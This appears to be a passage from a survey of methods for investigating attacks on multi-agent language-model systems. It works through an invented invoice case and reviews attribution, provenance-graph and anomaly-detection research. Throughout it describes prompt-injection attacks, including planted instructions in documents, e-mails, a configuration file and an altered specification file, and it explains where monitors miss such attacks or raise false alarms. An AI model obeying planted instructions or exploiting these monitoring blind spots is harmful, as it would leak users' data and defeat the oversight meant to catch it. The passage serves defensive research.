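An attack, unlike an accidental error, can also be designed to mislead the investigator. Text planted for a model that reads the log could make it blame the wrong agent. Yun and colleagues designed an attack of this general kind, meant to shift attribution to a harmless input, but the attack text did not reach the agent in any of the 214 completed runs. Their evidence therefore doesn't show whether such misdirection works.

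Finally, models tested on a benchmark of failures are told that something went wrong, while an investigator of a suspected attack has to allow for innocent explanations. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on operating-system logs from 51 scenarios, some with simulated attacks and some harmless. The models explained the attacks they found fairly accurately, but often reported harmless activity as an attack. Unusual names and large volumes of activity seemed to trigger many of these false alarms. A genuine Norden archive with an unfamiliar domain name might well trigger one too.

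Failure attribution can still narrow a search. In 77.8% of CatchBench cases, the labelled step was among the three that Duan and colleagues' method ranked highest. An investigator could start with the top-ranked steps and then check where the address came from and who ordered the e-mail.

### An agent whose job is to repeat

In the Norden run, the research agent passed on the attacker's content, whatever its instructions were. Whether it made a mistake is a separate question, since its instructions might have told it to quote documents faithfully. Duan and colleagues open with a simpler version of this problem, in which one agent repeats another's false claim and the error then appears in two records.

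If E4 had read "D7 states that copies must go to the archive", the research agent would have done its job, and the planner would have known that the claim rested on a single document. Instead, the research agent reported the sentence as a supplier requirement. This omits the source and presents a document's claim as an established fact, so it is a poor quotation even if every other word is exact.

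A counterfactual test would not distinguish these two versions. Deleting the sentence from E4 would probably prevent E7 in both, because the planner could not order copies to an address it had never seen. The report was therefore probably necessary for the leak, but to decide whether it was also a fault, an investigator needs the research agent's instructions, which the Norden log doesn't contain.

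### Two agents at fault

Suppose the research agent should have named its source and the planner should have confirmed any new address with the user. Neither did, and either could have prevented the leak by acting correctly. If the leak counts as failure, both errors are decisive. The Who&When rule selects the earlier one, so the research agent gets all the blame. That rule makes scoring simple, but the order of the errors does not show which was worse or which the firm could fix more easily.

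The reverse case, in which two research agents both find D7 and report the requirement separately, is more awkward. If an investigator corrects only one report and reruns the rest, the planner still learns of the address from the other. Neither report therefore appears to make a difference on its own, although together they led to the order. Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids this result by requiring the later actions to be corrected too, but this corrects the second report along with the first and again blames whichever agent wrote first.

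Some newer work allows a failure to have more than one culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which experts can attribute one failure in several valid ways and record their reasons, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some Who&When Pro failures have more than one accepted answer. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* lets a reviewer list primary and contributing causes. For the two-fault Norden run, a finding that names both agents and the duty each neglected would be more accurate than a ranking, and the firm would learn of two places where it could have stopped the leak.

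### A departure without an injection

An agent can also do something unauthorised without any attacker. If D7 had never existed and the planner had decided by itself that invoices should go to an outside archive, the log would still show which agent gave the order and which carried it out, but there would be no injection source or injection point to find. A method like the one in *RecordRoute*, which always picks the highest-scoring entry, would still return one.

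Yun and colleagues used fixed rules to count incidents of unauthorised action and found 23 in 694 completed runs. Five of these occurred in the 262 runs in which the agent received no attack text. The other 18 occurred in two groups totalling 432 runs, and the text reached the agent in 378 of those. If the groups were otherwise comparable, the rate without attack text would predict about eight incidents in the 432 runs. The comparison shows why finding an attack text and an unauthorised action in the same log doesn't prove that the text caused the action, although five incidents are too few for a precise rate and the rules left 277 runs unresolved.

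The strings in the action can help an investigator trace its source. If the archive address did not appear in any record before the planner's order, the planner might have made it up, giving the investigator reason to suspect the model or its instructions rather than an outsider. That inference holds only if the log contains everything the planner had read, including its standing instructions and any notes from earlier runs.

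## Rebuilding the chain of events from logs

To find out what the planner had read before it ordered the copies, an investigator has to work backwards through the log and note which earlier entries each entry could have depended on. A provenance graph records these dependencies systematically. For a run of agents, its nodes include the agents, the data they read, files and processes, and each edge has a direction and a time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of these methods for agents, explains that a plain log gives the order of events, while the graph also shows which events depended on which.

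### The Norden run as a graph

Each entry in the Norden log adds one edge, and most add a node.

| Entry | New nodes | New edge |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | User, planner | User → planner |
| E2 | Research agent | Planner → research agent |
| E3 | D7 | D7 → research agent |
| E4 | None | Research agent → planner |
| E5 | Mail agent | Planner → mail agent |
| E6 | Finance address | Mail agent → finance address |
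| E7 | Archive address | Mail agent → archive address |

Each arrow points in the direction the information moved. At E3 the research agent called the search tool, but the arrow starts at D7 because the text travelled from D7 to the agent. A fuller graph would also have nodes for the search tool and the e-mail tool, which matters if an attacker might control one of them. The invoices have no node because no log entry records their arrival, so the graph can't show how the mail agent obtained the copies it sent at E7.

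E2 and E4 form a loop, from the planner to the research agent and back. *Minos* defines a provenance graph as having no loops. The Norden graph can meet this condition if each agent gets a new node every time it acts, so that the planner that wrote E2 and the planner that wrote E5 are separate nodes. The version in the table keeps one node per agent and relies on the edges' times instead.

### Searching backwards from an alert

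A backward search starts at E7, the edge that raised the alert, and goes to the node it came from, the mail agent. It adds every earlier edge that leads into that node, then repeats this for the nodes those edges came from until no earlier edges remain.

Before E7, the mail agent had received only E5, which came from the planner, so the search moves to the planner. Before sending E5, the planner had received E1 from the user and E4 from the research agent. Before sending E4, the research agent had received E2 from the planner and E3 from D7. Nothing leads into D7, and the planner had received only E1 before it wrote E2.

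The search returns every entry except E6. It finds the whole attack chain, along with E1 and E2, and traces the alert to two origins, the user and D7. Both are causes in the ordinary sense, since no e-mail would have gone out without the user's request. The investigator still has to read E1 and see that the user never asked for copies to decide which origin accounts for the archive.

A forward search from D7 shows what the planted document might have affected. It passes through E4 and E5 and reaches both e-mails, including the one to finance that the user wanted. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which studies attacks that spread between agents, turns this kind of search into a safety rule under which everything an agent writes after reading contaminated text counts as contaminated, and only a procedure outside the model can clear it. The paper accepts that the rule will mark too much,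 because the aim is to let nothing through. The rule is less useful to an investigator who wants to know what D7 did, because it marks E6 as well as E7.

### Why the candidate causes multiply

The Norden graph is small because each agent has read little. Suppose a single agent produces a log of 20 entries, and each entry enters the agent's context before the agent writes the next. Any entry might then depend on any earlier one. The last entry has 19 possible direct causes, and the whole log has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible dependencies. A chain of dependencies from the first entry to the last can include or skip each of the 18 entries between them, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible chains, and each further entry doubles that number.

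Delegating work to separate agents reduces the number of direct causes of an action, because each agent has its own context, but it doesn't reduce the number of indirect causes. The mail agent had read only the planner's order, so E7 has one direct cause outside the agent itself. That order could depend on everything the planner had read, including a report that could depend on everything the research agent had read. If the agents keep notes between runs, some of the possible causes are in older logs.

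Drawing finer edges can reduce the number of candidates. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph from the user's request and the tool calls, and gives each argument of a call its own edges to the sources of its value. In the Norden run, the recipient of E6 would have an edge from the user's request, and the recipient of E7 would have one from the search. Tracing back from the recipient of E7 would then reach D7 without also returning E1 as a source of the address.

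*Agent-Sentry* also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value, which it calls the value's depth. The archive address has a depth of one if the search is the only untrusted source. It would have a depth of two if D7 had instead pointed to a web page that contained the address. If a recorded source doesn't match anything in the graph, the method treats the value as hostile. These edges show where an address came from, but not why the agent sent an e-mail at all. A graph of tool calls also leaves out the agents between them, so it would not show that the research agent had passed the address on.

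Another way is to search back only from actions that could do harm. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which starts from each sensitive call in a finished log, such as one that sends an e-mail, and considers only the outside sources with a path to it. It looks for each source's content in the call's arguments, first by exact matches and then by similar wording or meaning. If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call without the source.

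Cai, Wen and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a system that treats any path from an outside source to a sensitive call as strong evidence that information flowed along it. This rule also flags harmless work, because an agent that reads web pages and writes a report follows the same path whether or not a malicious page has altered the report. On 400 scenarios, half of them with a real flow, FIDES had an F1 of 0.52 and NeuroTaint had 0.93. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported flows that are real, and recall, the share of real flows that are reported. The gap may be this large partly because Cai, Wen and colleagues wrote the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for.

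### How AScope rebuilds a run

AScope is a system for reconstructing attacks that span several agents and the computer they run on. Cai, Wei and colleagues first posted it in March 2026 under the name MAScope. It combines the agents' log with the operating system's log, picks out the most suspicious paths, and gives them to a language model to judge.

Separate collectors record the two logs, so the first step is to align them. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, a poster by Wei, Shen and colleagues on the earlier version, describes how the system matches records using synchronised clocks and shared identifiers, such as process numbers and file paths. In the current version, each edge of the combined graph has a layer (agent or operating system), a subject, a relation, an object and a time.

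In the poster's example, a planning agent divides a request among three others. A web agent downloads a file called config.pdf, a code agent reads it and updates a script, and an executor agent runs the script. The agents' log could show only these three ordinary steps. According to the operating system's log, the script then read a private SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and sent it to an unknown address. The combined graph connects that transmission to the downloaded file.

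For the Norden run, the operating system's log would probably add less. If the firm sends all its e-mail through its own mail server, that log shows a connection to the same server at both E6 and E7, and the two recipients appear only in the agents' log.

Next, a language model reads the messages, tool results and files in the log and extracts sensitive items, such as passwords, contact details, network addresses and commands. It must assign each item to one of five categories and a subcategory. This requirement raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's precision from 42.6% to 72.5% but lowered its recall from 72.1% to 54.4%, so it missed almost half of the sensitive items. The three other models that Cai, Wei and colleagues tested also gained precision and lost recall.

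AScope then scores each event. An item's sensitivity s(y) is a base value for its category plus an increment for each warning sign, such as a random-looking string or an external destination. The weight of an event e is

w(e) = (sum of s(y) over its items) × α × (1 + β if the destination is untrusted),

where α depends on the type of event. People assigned risk values to sample records, and their averages gave the base values and α. Contact details have a base value of 0.68. With no warning signs, a message between agents that contains one contact detail has a weight of 0.68 × 0.31 ≈ 0.21. The same detail in a network transmission to a trusted destination has a weight of 0.68 × 0.78 ≈ 0.53.

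The score of a path adds up the weights of its events and discounts the earlier ones. If the path has m events and event i happened at time tᵢ, then

Score = Σ γ^(tₘ − tᵢ) × w(eᵢ),

where γ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. For illustration, take three events one step apart with weights of 1, 2 and 6, and let γ be 0.9. The first event happened two steps before the end, so its weight counts 0.9² = 0.81 times. The score is

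0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 8.61.

Most of this score comes from the last event, which is reasonable when the harm comes at the end. But the decay gives little weight to the early events of a slow attack. If 20 steps separated the first event from the last, the first would contribute only about 0.12. Adding up the events can also favour long paths over dangerous ones. With the same decay factor, 19 consecutive events with a weight of 1 score about 8.65, slightly more than the path that ends with a weight of 6. How much either effect matters in AScope depends on its unit of time and its decay factor γ, for which Cai, Wei and colleagues don't report a value.

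The paths with the highest scores go to a second language model, the supervisor, which checks each of them in three ways:

- **Intent:** do the actions fit the task that the user approved?
- **Data flow:** did sensitive information reach an untrusted destination?
- **Control flow:** did an agent or process with low privileges cause an action that needs higher ones?

For each path, the supervisor returns yes or no and a short statement of the evidence. The path from D7 to E7 should fail the data-flow check if the archive's domain isn't on the firm's list of trusted destinations.

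The intent check is less certain to catch it, because AScope derives the approved task from the user's first request and the plan the agent declares. If the planner declared its plan before E3, the plan would not include the archive. If it declared the plan after reading E4, the plan could include the archive, and the attacker would have influenced the standard used to judge the attack.

### Ten scenarios with both logs

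Cai, Wei and colleagues tested AScope on ten attacks in five multi-agent applications they built, with about 2,000 log entries per scenario. They marked the malicious nodes and the complete attack paths by hand. AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes and flagged two harmless nodes as malicious, for an F1 of 85.3%. It recovered 13 of the 23 paths and reported three wrong ones, for an F1 of 66.7%.

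The path result is more relevant to attribution, because a list of malicious nodes doesn't give the route between them. AScope recovered at least one path in every scenario, but recovered all paths only in the scenario that had just one. Cai, Wei and colleagues explain that AScope may merge paths that share a node, and the merged path then doesn't exactly match the marked paths. An investigator might still be able to follow a merged path, but would have to separate the branches by hand.

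The graph seems to have made a large difference. When the same supervisor applied the same policies to the raw logs, the F1 for nodes fell to 21.9%. AScope scored 62.0% without extracting sensitive items and 78.3% without analyzing paths. A language model that has to find a few dozen relevant records among thousands evidently benefits when a program connects and ranks them first.

The test set has only ten scenarios, and the people who designed AScope also designed the attacks and marked the answers. All ten scenarios contain an attack, so the two harmless nodes are false alarms within attacked runs. The test does not measure how often AScope would raise an alarm about a run in which nothing went wrong.

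### The same method with only the agents' log

A second experiment does without the operating system's log. It uses AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks in banking, chat, travel and office work, in which tool results contain planted instructions. Because the tools are simulated, there are no real processes or network connections to record. Cai, Wei and colleagues took saved runs from tests of one type of attack and counted a run as compromised only if AgentDojo's own checker found that the attacker's goal had been achieved.

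They compared AScope with AlignmentCheck, which Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LlamaFirewall*, Meta's open-source set of protections for agents. AlignmentCheck prompts a language model with a few examples to examine an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal. It does not build a graph. Both systems received the same records and used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

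Each system caught 284 of the 288 compromised runs. They differed in how many of the other 357 runs they falsely flagged, as the counts for each part of AgentDojo show.

| Part | Runs without a successful attack | False alarms, AlignmentCheck | False alarms, AScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 70 | 5 | 14 |
| Slack (chat) | 29 | 2 | 18 |
| Travel | 144 | 10 | 28 |
| Workspace (office) | 114 | 18 | 21 |
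| All | 357 | 35 (9.8%) | 81 (22.7%) |

The systems disagreed on 46 runs, all of them false alarms by AScope. They disagreed most in the chat tasks, where AScope flagged 18 of the 29 uncompromised runs, and hardly at all in the office tasks.

Some of these alarms may have flagged real attacks that did not succeed, because the agent read a planted instruction and refused it, or started to follow it but failed to carry it out. AgentDojo's checker counts such runs as uncompromised, but a security team might still want to know about them. Someone who only needs to know whether data left the company would have to inspect 81 runs unnecessarily, compared with 35 for AlignmentCheck.

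Cai, Wei and colleagues conclude that AScope has difficulty separating failed attacks from successful ones without evidence from the operating system. The missing evidence may explain some of its false alarms, but AlignmentCheck also lacked it and raised fewer than half as many. The agents' log therefore contained enough information to clear at least those 46 runs, so AScope's additional errors must come from how it selected, arranged or judged the records. Its paths may connect a planted instruction to later actions whether or not the agent obeyed it, which would give the supervisor a suspicious sequence without the text in which the agent declined.

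Comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much the operating system's log helps, because they also differ in run length, number of agents, attacks and items scored. A more direct test would run AScope on the ten scenarios without the operating system's records. For now, the results suggest that a graph helps when the relevant events are scattered over a long log or happen outside the agents' view. In AgentDojo's simulated tasks, a model that read the agent's reasoning directly did just as well at detecting attacks, with fewer mistakes. A graph could still help with attribution there, since it shows the path from the source to the action, but this comparison scored only the verdicts.

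### Treating the log as a program

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph from the agents' log alone and reports far fewer false alarms. It starts from the program-dependence graph used in compiler research, which connects each statement in a program to the statements that supply its data or decide whether it runs. *AgentArmor* treats an agent's run as a program, with the prompts, tool calls and tool results as its statements.

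AgentArmor, developed at ByteDance, records the order of events in a control-flow graph and the movement of data in a data-flow graph, then merges the dependencies from both. It splits every tool call into the tool's name and arguments. A language model reads everything that came before the call and decides which items led the agent to choose the tool and which supplied each argument. At E7, it might connect the choice of the e-mail tool to the planner's order, and the recipient to D7. These separate edges show an investigator why the agent sent an e-mail and why it went to that address.

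AgentArmor uses a registry to add effects that the log omits. For example, the tool that copies a code repository also creates a folder on the computer, so AgentArmor adds that folder to the graph and links it to the address the repository was copied from.

AgentArmor then assigns every node a confidentiality level and an integrity level, which is how far the system can trust it. A node with several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. AgentArmor blocks a step if secret data would flow to a less protected place, or if untrusted data would influence something that requires trust. In the Norden run, D7 would have low integrity, the recipient of E7 would inherit it, and a rule that recipients need high integrity would stop the e-mail.

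The same rule could cause a false alarm in the second Norden run, where the user supplies the archive address in E1 and D7 also contains it. If the language model connects the recipient only to the user's request, AgentArmor allows the e-mail. If the model also adds an edge between the recipient and D7, the recipient takes D7's lower integrity, and AgentArmor blocks an e-mail that the user asked for.

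With GPT-4o as the agent, Wang and colleagues tested nine kinds of attack from AgentDojo. AgentArmor lowered the share of successful attacks from 28% to 4%. It stopped 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless cases. With GPT-4o mini, it stopped 85% of such attacks and wrongly stopped 8% of harmless cases. These numbers are not directly comparable with AScope's, since the agents, the attacks and the way of counting differ, and the models date from 2024. They are still evidence that a graph built only from application logs can avoid producing many false alarms. AgentArmor's edges are finer than AScope's, and it has descriptions of the tools, which may account for some of the difference.

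AgentArmor did worst against attacks that contain a plain, undisguised command, stopping 40% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and do exactly what it says, and the attacker has added a command to the notice. If AgentArmor forbids this kind of delegation, it catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Either way, the graph correctly connects the action to the notice, but it doesn't show how much authority the user meant to give the landlord.

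Wang and colleagues tested their method on AgentDojo's existing attacks, though they call it insensitive to attacks adapted to it. They concede that errors in the language model's reasoning could let an attack through, for instance if text in D7 persuaded the model that the recipient came from the user. Drawing the edges is also the slowest step. Building the graph took about 70% of AgentArmor's average running time of 21 seconds and used about 13,600 tokens.

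### From the log to the line of code

A path in any of these graphs may end at "the agent searched the knowledge base", which is too vague for the people repairing the application. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) looks for the compromise entry point, the function call in the application's source code that first brought in the malicious content. It identifies this call by function name, file and line number.

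The main example is GPT-Researcher, an application that searches for information and writes reports. A user complains that a report on Nvidia's share price contains false information. An analyst can tell from the log that the model didn't invent it and that it didn't come from a web page, which leaves a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the log doesn't record individual function calls, and the source code contains 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside content. The analyst discards the calls that can't lead to the code that printed the log messages. This still leaves 1,518, which would take hours to check by hand.

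Cai, Kim and Liu's tool, Origin, analyses the source code before anyone investigates an incident. It traces which variables the result of each call could reach and connects those variables to the functions that contain them. It then groups the functions by what they do for the agent, such as receiving input, acting, recalling stored information or assembling prompts. Developers label the functions that deal directly with information sources, which made up between 2.4% and 8.9% of the functions in the applications tested. Rules extend the labels to the rest.

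The analyst can now ask whether stored information could flow into a prompt, and from the prompt into an action. In the Nvidia case, this query reduces the graph from 7,284 variables to 2,213. The analyst picks a likely start and end from the result and asks for the paths between them. Origin returns four paths. One matches the attack and begins at the call that loads a document from the knowledge base.

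Cai, Kim and Liu applied Origin to eight incidents in five open-source applications. In every case the analyst narrowed the candidates to the correct one. This took four queries for three incidents with two phases and two queries for the other five. The first query ruled out between 64% and 94% of the variables. Three existing code analysers succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, even though Cai, Kim and Liu gave them the start and end points of the attack. They failed mostly because they lost track of the data when it passed through indirect function calls, outside libraries, files or databases. The tool's designers carried out the eight case studies themselves, so the results show that the method can work but not how well an analyst unfamiliar with it would do.

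One incident resembles the Norden run. In MetaGPT, a system of agents that write software, an architect agent saves a specification to a file, and an engineer agent reads the file and writes the code. The attacker changes the saved file before the engineer reads it. The agents exchange no suspicious messages, and the engineer correctly implements a false specification. Origin traced the harmful code to the function call that read the file.

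Origin analyses what the code could do, so the analyst needs the log to establish which of the possible paths the run took. Origin also needs the source code, and it covers applications in which that code fixes the order of the agent's activities. Cai, Kim and Liu exclude agents whose language model chooses the next step at runtime, because such an agent's code doesn't determine which tool brought in the content. SWE-agent, a programming agent that chooses its tools in a loop, is a partial exception. Origin found the entry point because the malicious text arrived before the loop began. If the Norden planner chooses at runtime which agents to call and in what order, Origin could at best locate the code that loads documents like D7, and the analyst would have to use the log to trace the path from there to E7.

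## Detecting departures from normal execution

Most of these reconstructions start from an alert or a complaint. If nobody has noticed the e-mail at E7, investigators need another way to find the Norden run among the thousands that the firm's agents complete. They can use anomaly detection, which uses past logs to model which agents usually act, which tools they call, in what order and how long they take, then scores each new run by how far it departs from that pattern. James P. Anderson Co. proposed much the same method for mainframe users in 1980.

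### Turning a departure into a score

A simple detector needs only counts. Suppose the firm has kept the logs of 1,000 earlier invoice runs. In 100 of them the mail agent sent two e-mails instead of one, and in two it wrote to an address outside the firm. If p is the share of past runs that contained an event, a common score is

score = −log₂ p,

which is higher for rarer events. A second e-mail scores −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.3, and an outside recipient scores −log₂ 0.002 ≈ 9.0. With the alarm threshold at 8, the recipient of E7 would raise an alarm and the extra e-mail alone would not. An event with no precedent has p = 0 and an infinite score, so designers usually add a small amount to every count.

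A detector that recorded only tool names would therefore miss E7. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists other signs that appear only across several messages, such as sudden bursts of activity, agents joining and leaving in unusual patterns, and repeated attempts to get personal information.

### Unusual runs and unauthorised runs

A high score means that a run is rare, not that it is unauthorised. Once a year, a user at the firm might ask the agents to send copies of every invoice to an outside auditor. The recipient, the number of attachments and the running time would all be far from normal, but the agents would be doing what the user asked.

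An unauthorised run can also look ordinary. Suppose the archive really belongs to Norden, and nearly every user asks for copies to go there. One user is disputing the invoices and asks only for the total, but the planner follows the notice in D7 and orders the copies as well. The agents, tools, recipients and order of events are the same as in a usual run, so the score is low even though this user never authorised the copies. Detecting this run requires comparing the action with the user's request.

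### Learning the usual order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns from a single agent's tool calls. The detector reads them from a gateway, software that passes every call and result between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

One test agent directs patients to clinic departments. It looks up the accepted keywords for symptoms, uses a tool to find the matching departments, and fetches a checklist from each. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it might fetch the orthopaedics checklist before or after the psychiatry one, and both orders are normal.

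To allow for this, TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels according to their order in past runs. The keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2, and the 18 checklist tools, one per department, on level 3. It then splits each run into short sequences with one tool from each level, such as keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics. There are 18 × 17 = 306 ordered ways to visit two different departments, but only 18 short sequences to learn.

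A language model then writes conditions for each sequence. For example, if past patients with knee pain and arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the conditions for orthopaedics list both symptoms. TraceAegis first checks whether the short sequences in a new run have occurred before. If they have, a language model checks the conditions. This second check flags a run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry, even though its steps occur in a familiar order.

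Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and an agent that submits purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 150 abnormal runs with an unfamiliar order of calls and 150 with a familiar order but the wrong content. The table shows how many of these runs DeepSeek-V3 caught with and without TraceAegis.

| Agent | Abnormal runs | Caught by the model alone | Caught with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
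| Clinic | 150 with an unfamiliar order | 120 | 141 |
| Clinic | 150 with a familiar order | 113 | 148 |
| Purchasing | 150 with an unfamiliar order | 143 | 150 |
| Purchasing | 150 with a familiar order | 84 | 130 |

The learned rules helped most with the familiar orders, where an investigator has the least evidence. Splitting the runs into levels mattered more than the conditions did. On the clinic runs, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the levels and to 0.908 without the conditions.

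However, some of these abnormal runs were not attacks. To produce a run with steps in a familiar order but the wrong content, Liu and colleagues told the purchasing agent to send a request for a "Supplier Audit Service" to the equipment division instead of the services division. The mistake is worth catching, but the agent did what its user asked. The results therefore measure how well TraceAegis finds departures from normal execution, only some of which are unauthorised.

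In the Norden run, both e-mails follow the search, so a check on the order of tools would pass E7. A check on conditions would detect it only if the recipient had become one of the conditions for sending e-mail. Even then, a single e-mail addressed to both finance and the archive might pass because the finance address matches. The model that checks conditions is instructed to count two sets as matching if at least one pair of items has a similar meaning, and to tolerate extra items.

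Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's security testers hid instructions in a configuration file, which made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 altered runs (94.3%). The study does not report a false alarm rate for the company's ordinary runs.

### Timing and text across several agents

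*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors whole multi-agent systems. It records when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a model and every use of a tool. From these records it calculates numerical features, such as running time and the number of tokens, and turns the text of each model's output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Solomon and colleagues train it only on harmless runs, of which they collected over 2,000 for each application. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between a run's features and their reconstruction. Because the network has learned to reconstruct normal runs, a high score suggests that a run departs from normal execution. One autoencoder processes the numerical features, another processes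 the text, and a combined version takes the compressed output of both.

The alarm applies to the whole run. A language model then assigns the run to a category, such as prompt injection or hallucination, or labels it benign. Another model reads the log and identifies the agent that first introduced the abnormal behaviour.

Each test used 200 runs, half of them harmless, with GPT-4o mini as the agents' model. These are the results for three kinds of attack, averaged over five repetitions.

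| Attack | Caught, combined | False alarms, combined | Caught, text only | False alarms, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on a web page | 94.2% | 6.0% | 91.2% | 9.2% |
| Instructions or false information in the user's prompt | 84.2% | 23.8% | 86.5% | 23.4% |
| Poisoned document database | 60.8% | 65.4% | 71.2% | 28.2% |

The web page attack led the agents from one deceptive link to the next, using up time and tokens, so it strongly affected the features that LumiMAS measures. LogBERT, a detector that uses only the sequence of log events, did slightly better on this attack, catching 97.0% with 5.2% false alarms. The Norden attack adds only one sentence to a report and one e-mail to the run, so it would probably be much harder to detect this way.

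On the poisoned database, the combined detector flagged harmless runs more often than attacked ones. The agents retrieved false information but otherwise worked normally, so timing did little to help detect the attacks. The text-only version did better but still missed over a quarter of the attacks.

Solomon and colleagues find that their method identifies the responsible agent better than the language-model judges they compare it with when the cause is an attack, but slightly worse when the cause is hallucination or bias. The method relies on the category assigned by the preceding model, which often mistook attacks for hallucinations. A wrong category could misdirect the search for the responsible agent.

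### Expected paths from the system's design

A newly installed multi-agent system has no past runs to learn from. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the system's configuration instead. A language model reads the agents' roles, tasks and tools, and lists the paths it expects ordinary and malicious runs to take. Security experts then correct the list. *SentinelAgent* rejects the option of treating every unexpected path as a possible attack because this would raise too many false alarms.

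SentinelAgent represents each run as a graph and can flag an agent or tool, a message or call between them, or a whole path. If a path matches one on its list of attacks, it rechecks the agents and messages on that path with a lower threshold. If the second check finds nothing, a person judges the case. The report identifies the agents involved and the point where the attacker's content entered.

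In one case study, an e-mail assistant uses a classifier agent to decide whether each incoming message is urgent. The classifier passes some of the less urgent messages to a responder agent, which answers them automatically. An attacker sends a message with instructions to reply to it and forward it to another address. The responder forwards it, including a link to a malicious website. The attack follows the same path as every automatic reply, from the inbox through the classifier and responder to the outgoing mail, so SentinelAgent needed evidence from the content, such as the instructions in the message and the unauthorised recipient.

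He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in this system and in Magentic-One. Their case studies show what an alarm would contain, but the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

*United We Log, Divided We Identify* (Rabieinejad, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decentralised approach to automated log analysis. It is part of a project that aims to turn raw logs of language-model calls into real-time, graph-based defences for Canadian security operations centres. The planned system would collect logs securely, parse their unstructured text, detect anomalies and display them on dashboards. Three of the researchers, Rabieinejad, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, have since published *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), on log-based threat detection and attribution for multi-agent systems. The project description gives no accuracy figures, so the comparison below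 covers only the other three systems.

| | TraceAegis | LumiMAS | SentinelAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the normal pattern | Tool calls in one agent's normal runs | Timing, token counts and text in a system's harmless runs | The system's configuration, corrected by experts |
| Level of the alarm | A run, with the sequence or condition that failed | A run | An agent or tool, a message or call, or a path |
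| Does it name an agent? | No, since it monitors only one | Yes, in a separate step after the alarm | Yes, along with the entry point |
| Measured accuracy | F1 of 0.965 (clinic) and 0.932 (purchasing) with DeepSeek-V3 | From 94.2% caught with 6.0% false alarms to 60.8% caught with 65.4% false alarms, depending on the attack | No rates, two case studies |

The figures in the last row come from different systems and attacks, so they don't show which detector is best. *GAMMAF* (2026) describes a similar problem with graph-based detectors for multi-agent systems, which lack a standard environment for training and evaluation, and proposes a common open-source framework.

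### Ten attacks in 10,000 runs

About half of the runs in these tests were abnormal. Attacks are likely to be much rarer in a working system, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false.

Suppose the firm's agents complete 10,000 runs in a month, and attackers hijack 10 of them. A detector catches 95% of hijacked runs and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. It then produces

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false ones.

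Of about 209 alarms, only 4.5% are real. In general, if q is the share of hijacked runs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

In a balanced test (q = 0.5), the same detector would have a precision of 0.95 / 0.97 ≈ 98%. Its precision is lower when harmless runs outnumber hijacked ones by 999 to 1.

The same calculation also works with the measured rates. For TraceAegis, the published precision, recall and accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 are consistent with a test of 300 abnormal and 300 harmless runs, with about 10 false alarms for the clinic agent and 21 for the purchasing agent. The table assumes that each detector performs as well in daily use as in its test.

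| Detector and test | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| TraceAegis, clinic | 9.6 | 333 | 2.8% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | 9.3 | 699 | 1.3% |
| LumiMAS combined, web page | 9.4 | 599 | 1.5% |
| LumiMAS combined, user's prompt | 8.4 | 2,378 | 0.4% |

The 22.7% false-alarm rate of MAScope (now called AScope) on AgentDojo would mean almost 2,300 false alarms.

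An operator could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but would then miss more attacks. LumiMAS's threshold is probably too low for systems where attacks are rare, because Solomon and colleagues chose the value with the best F1 on a validation set in which half the runs were anomalous.

For at least half of its alarms to be real, the detector in the example could raise at most 9.5 false alarms in 9,990 harmless runs, a rate of about 0.095%. The existing tests are too small to show that a detector's rate is this low. By a standard rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms in n harmless runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. For 300 runs this limit is 1%, about ten times too high. Showing a rate below 0.095% would take around 3,200 harmless runs with no false alarms.

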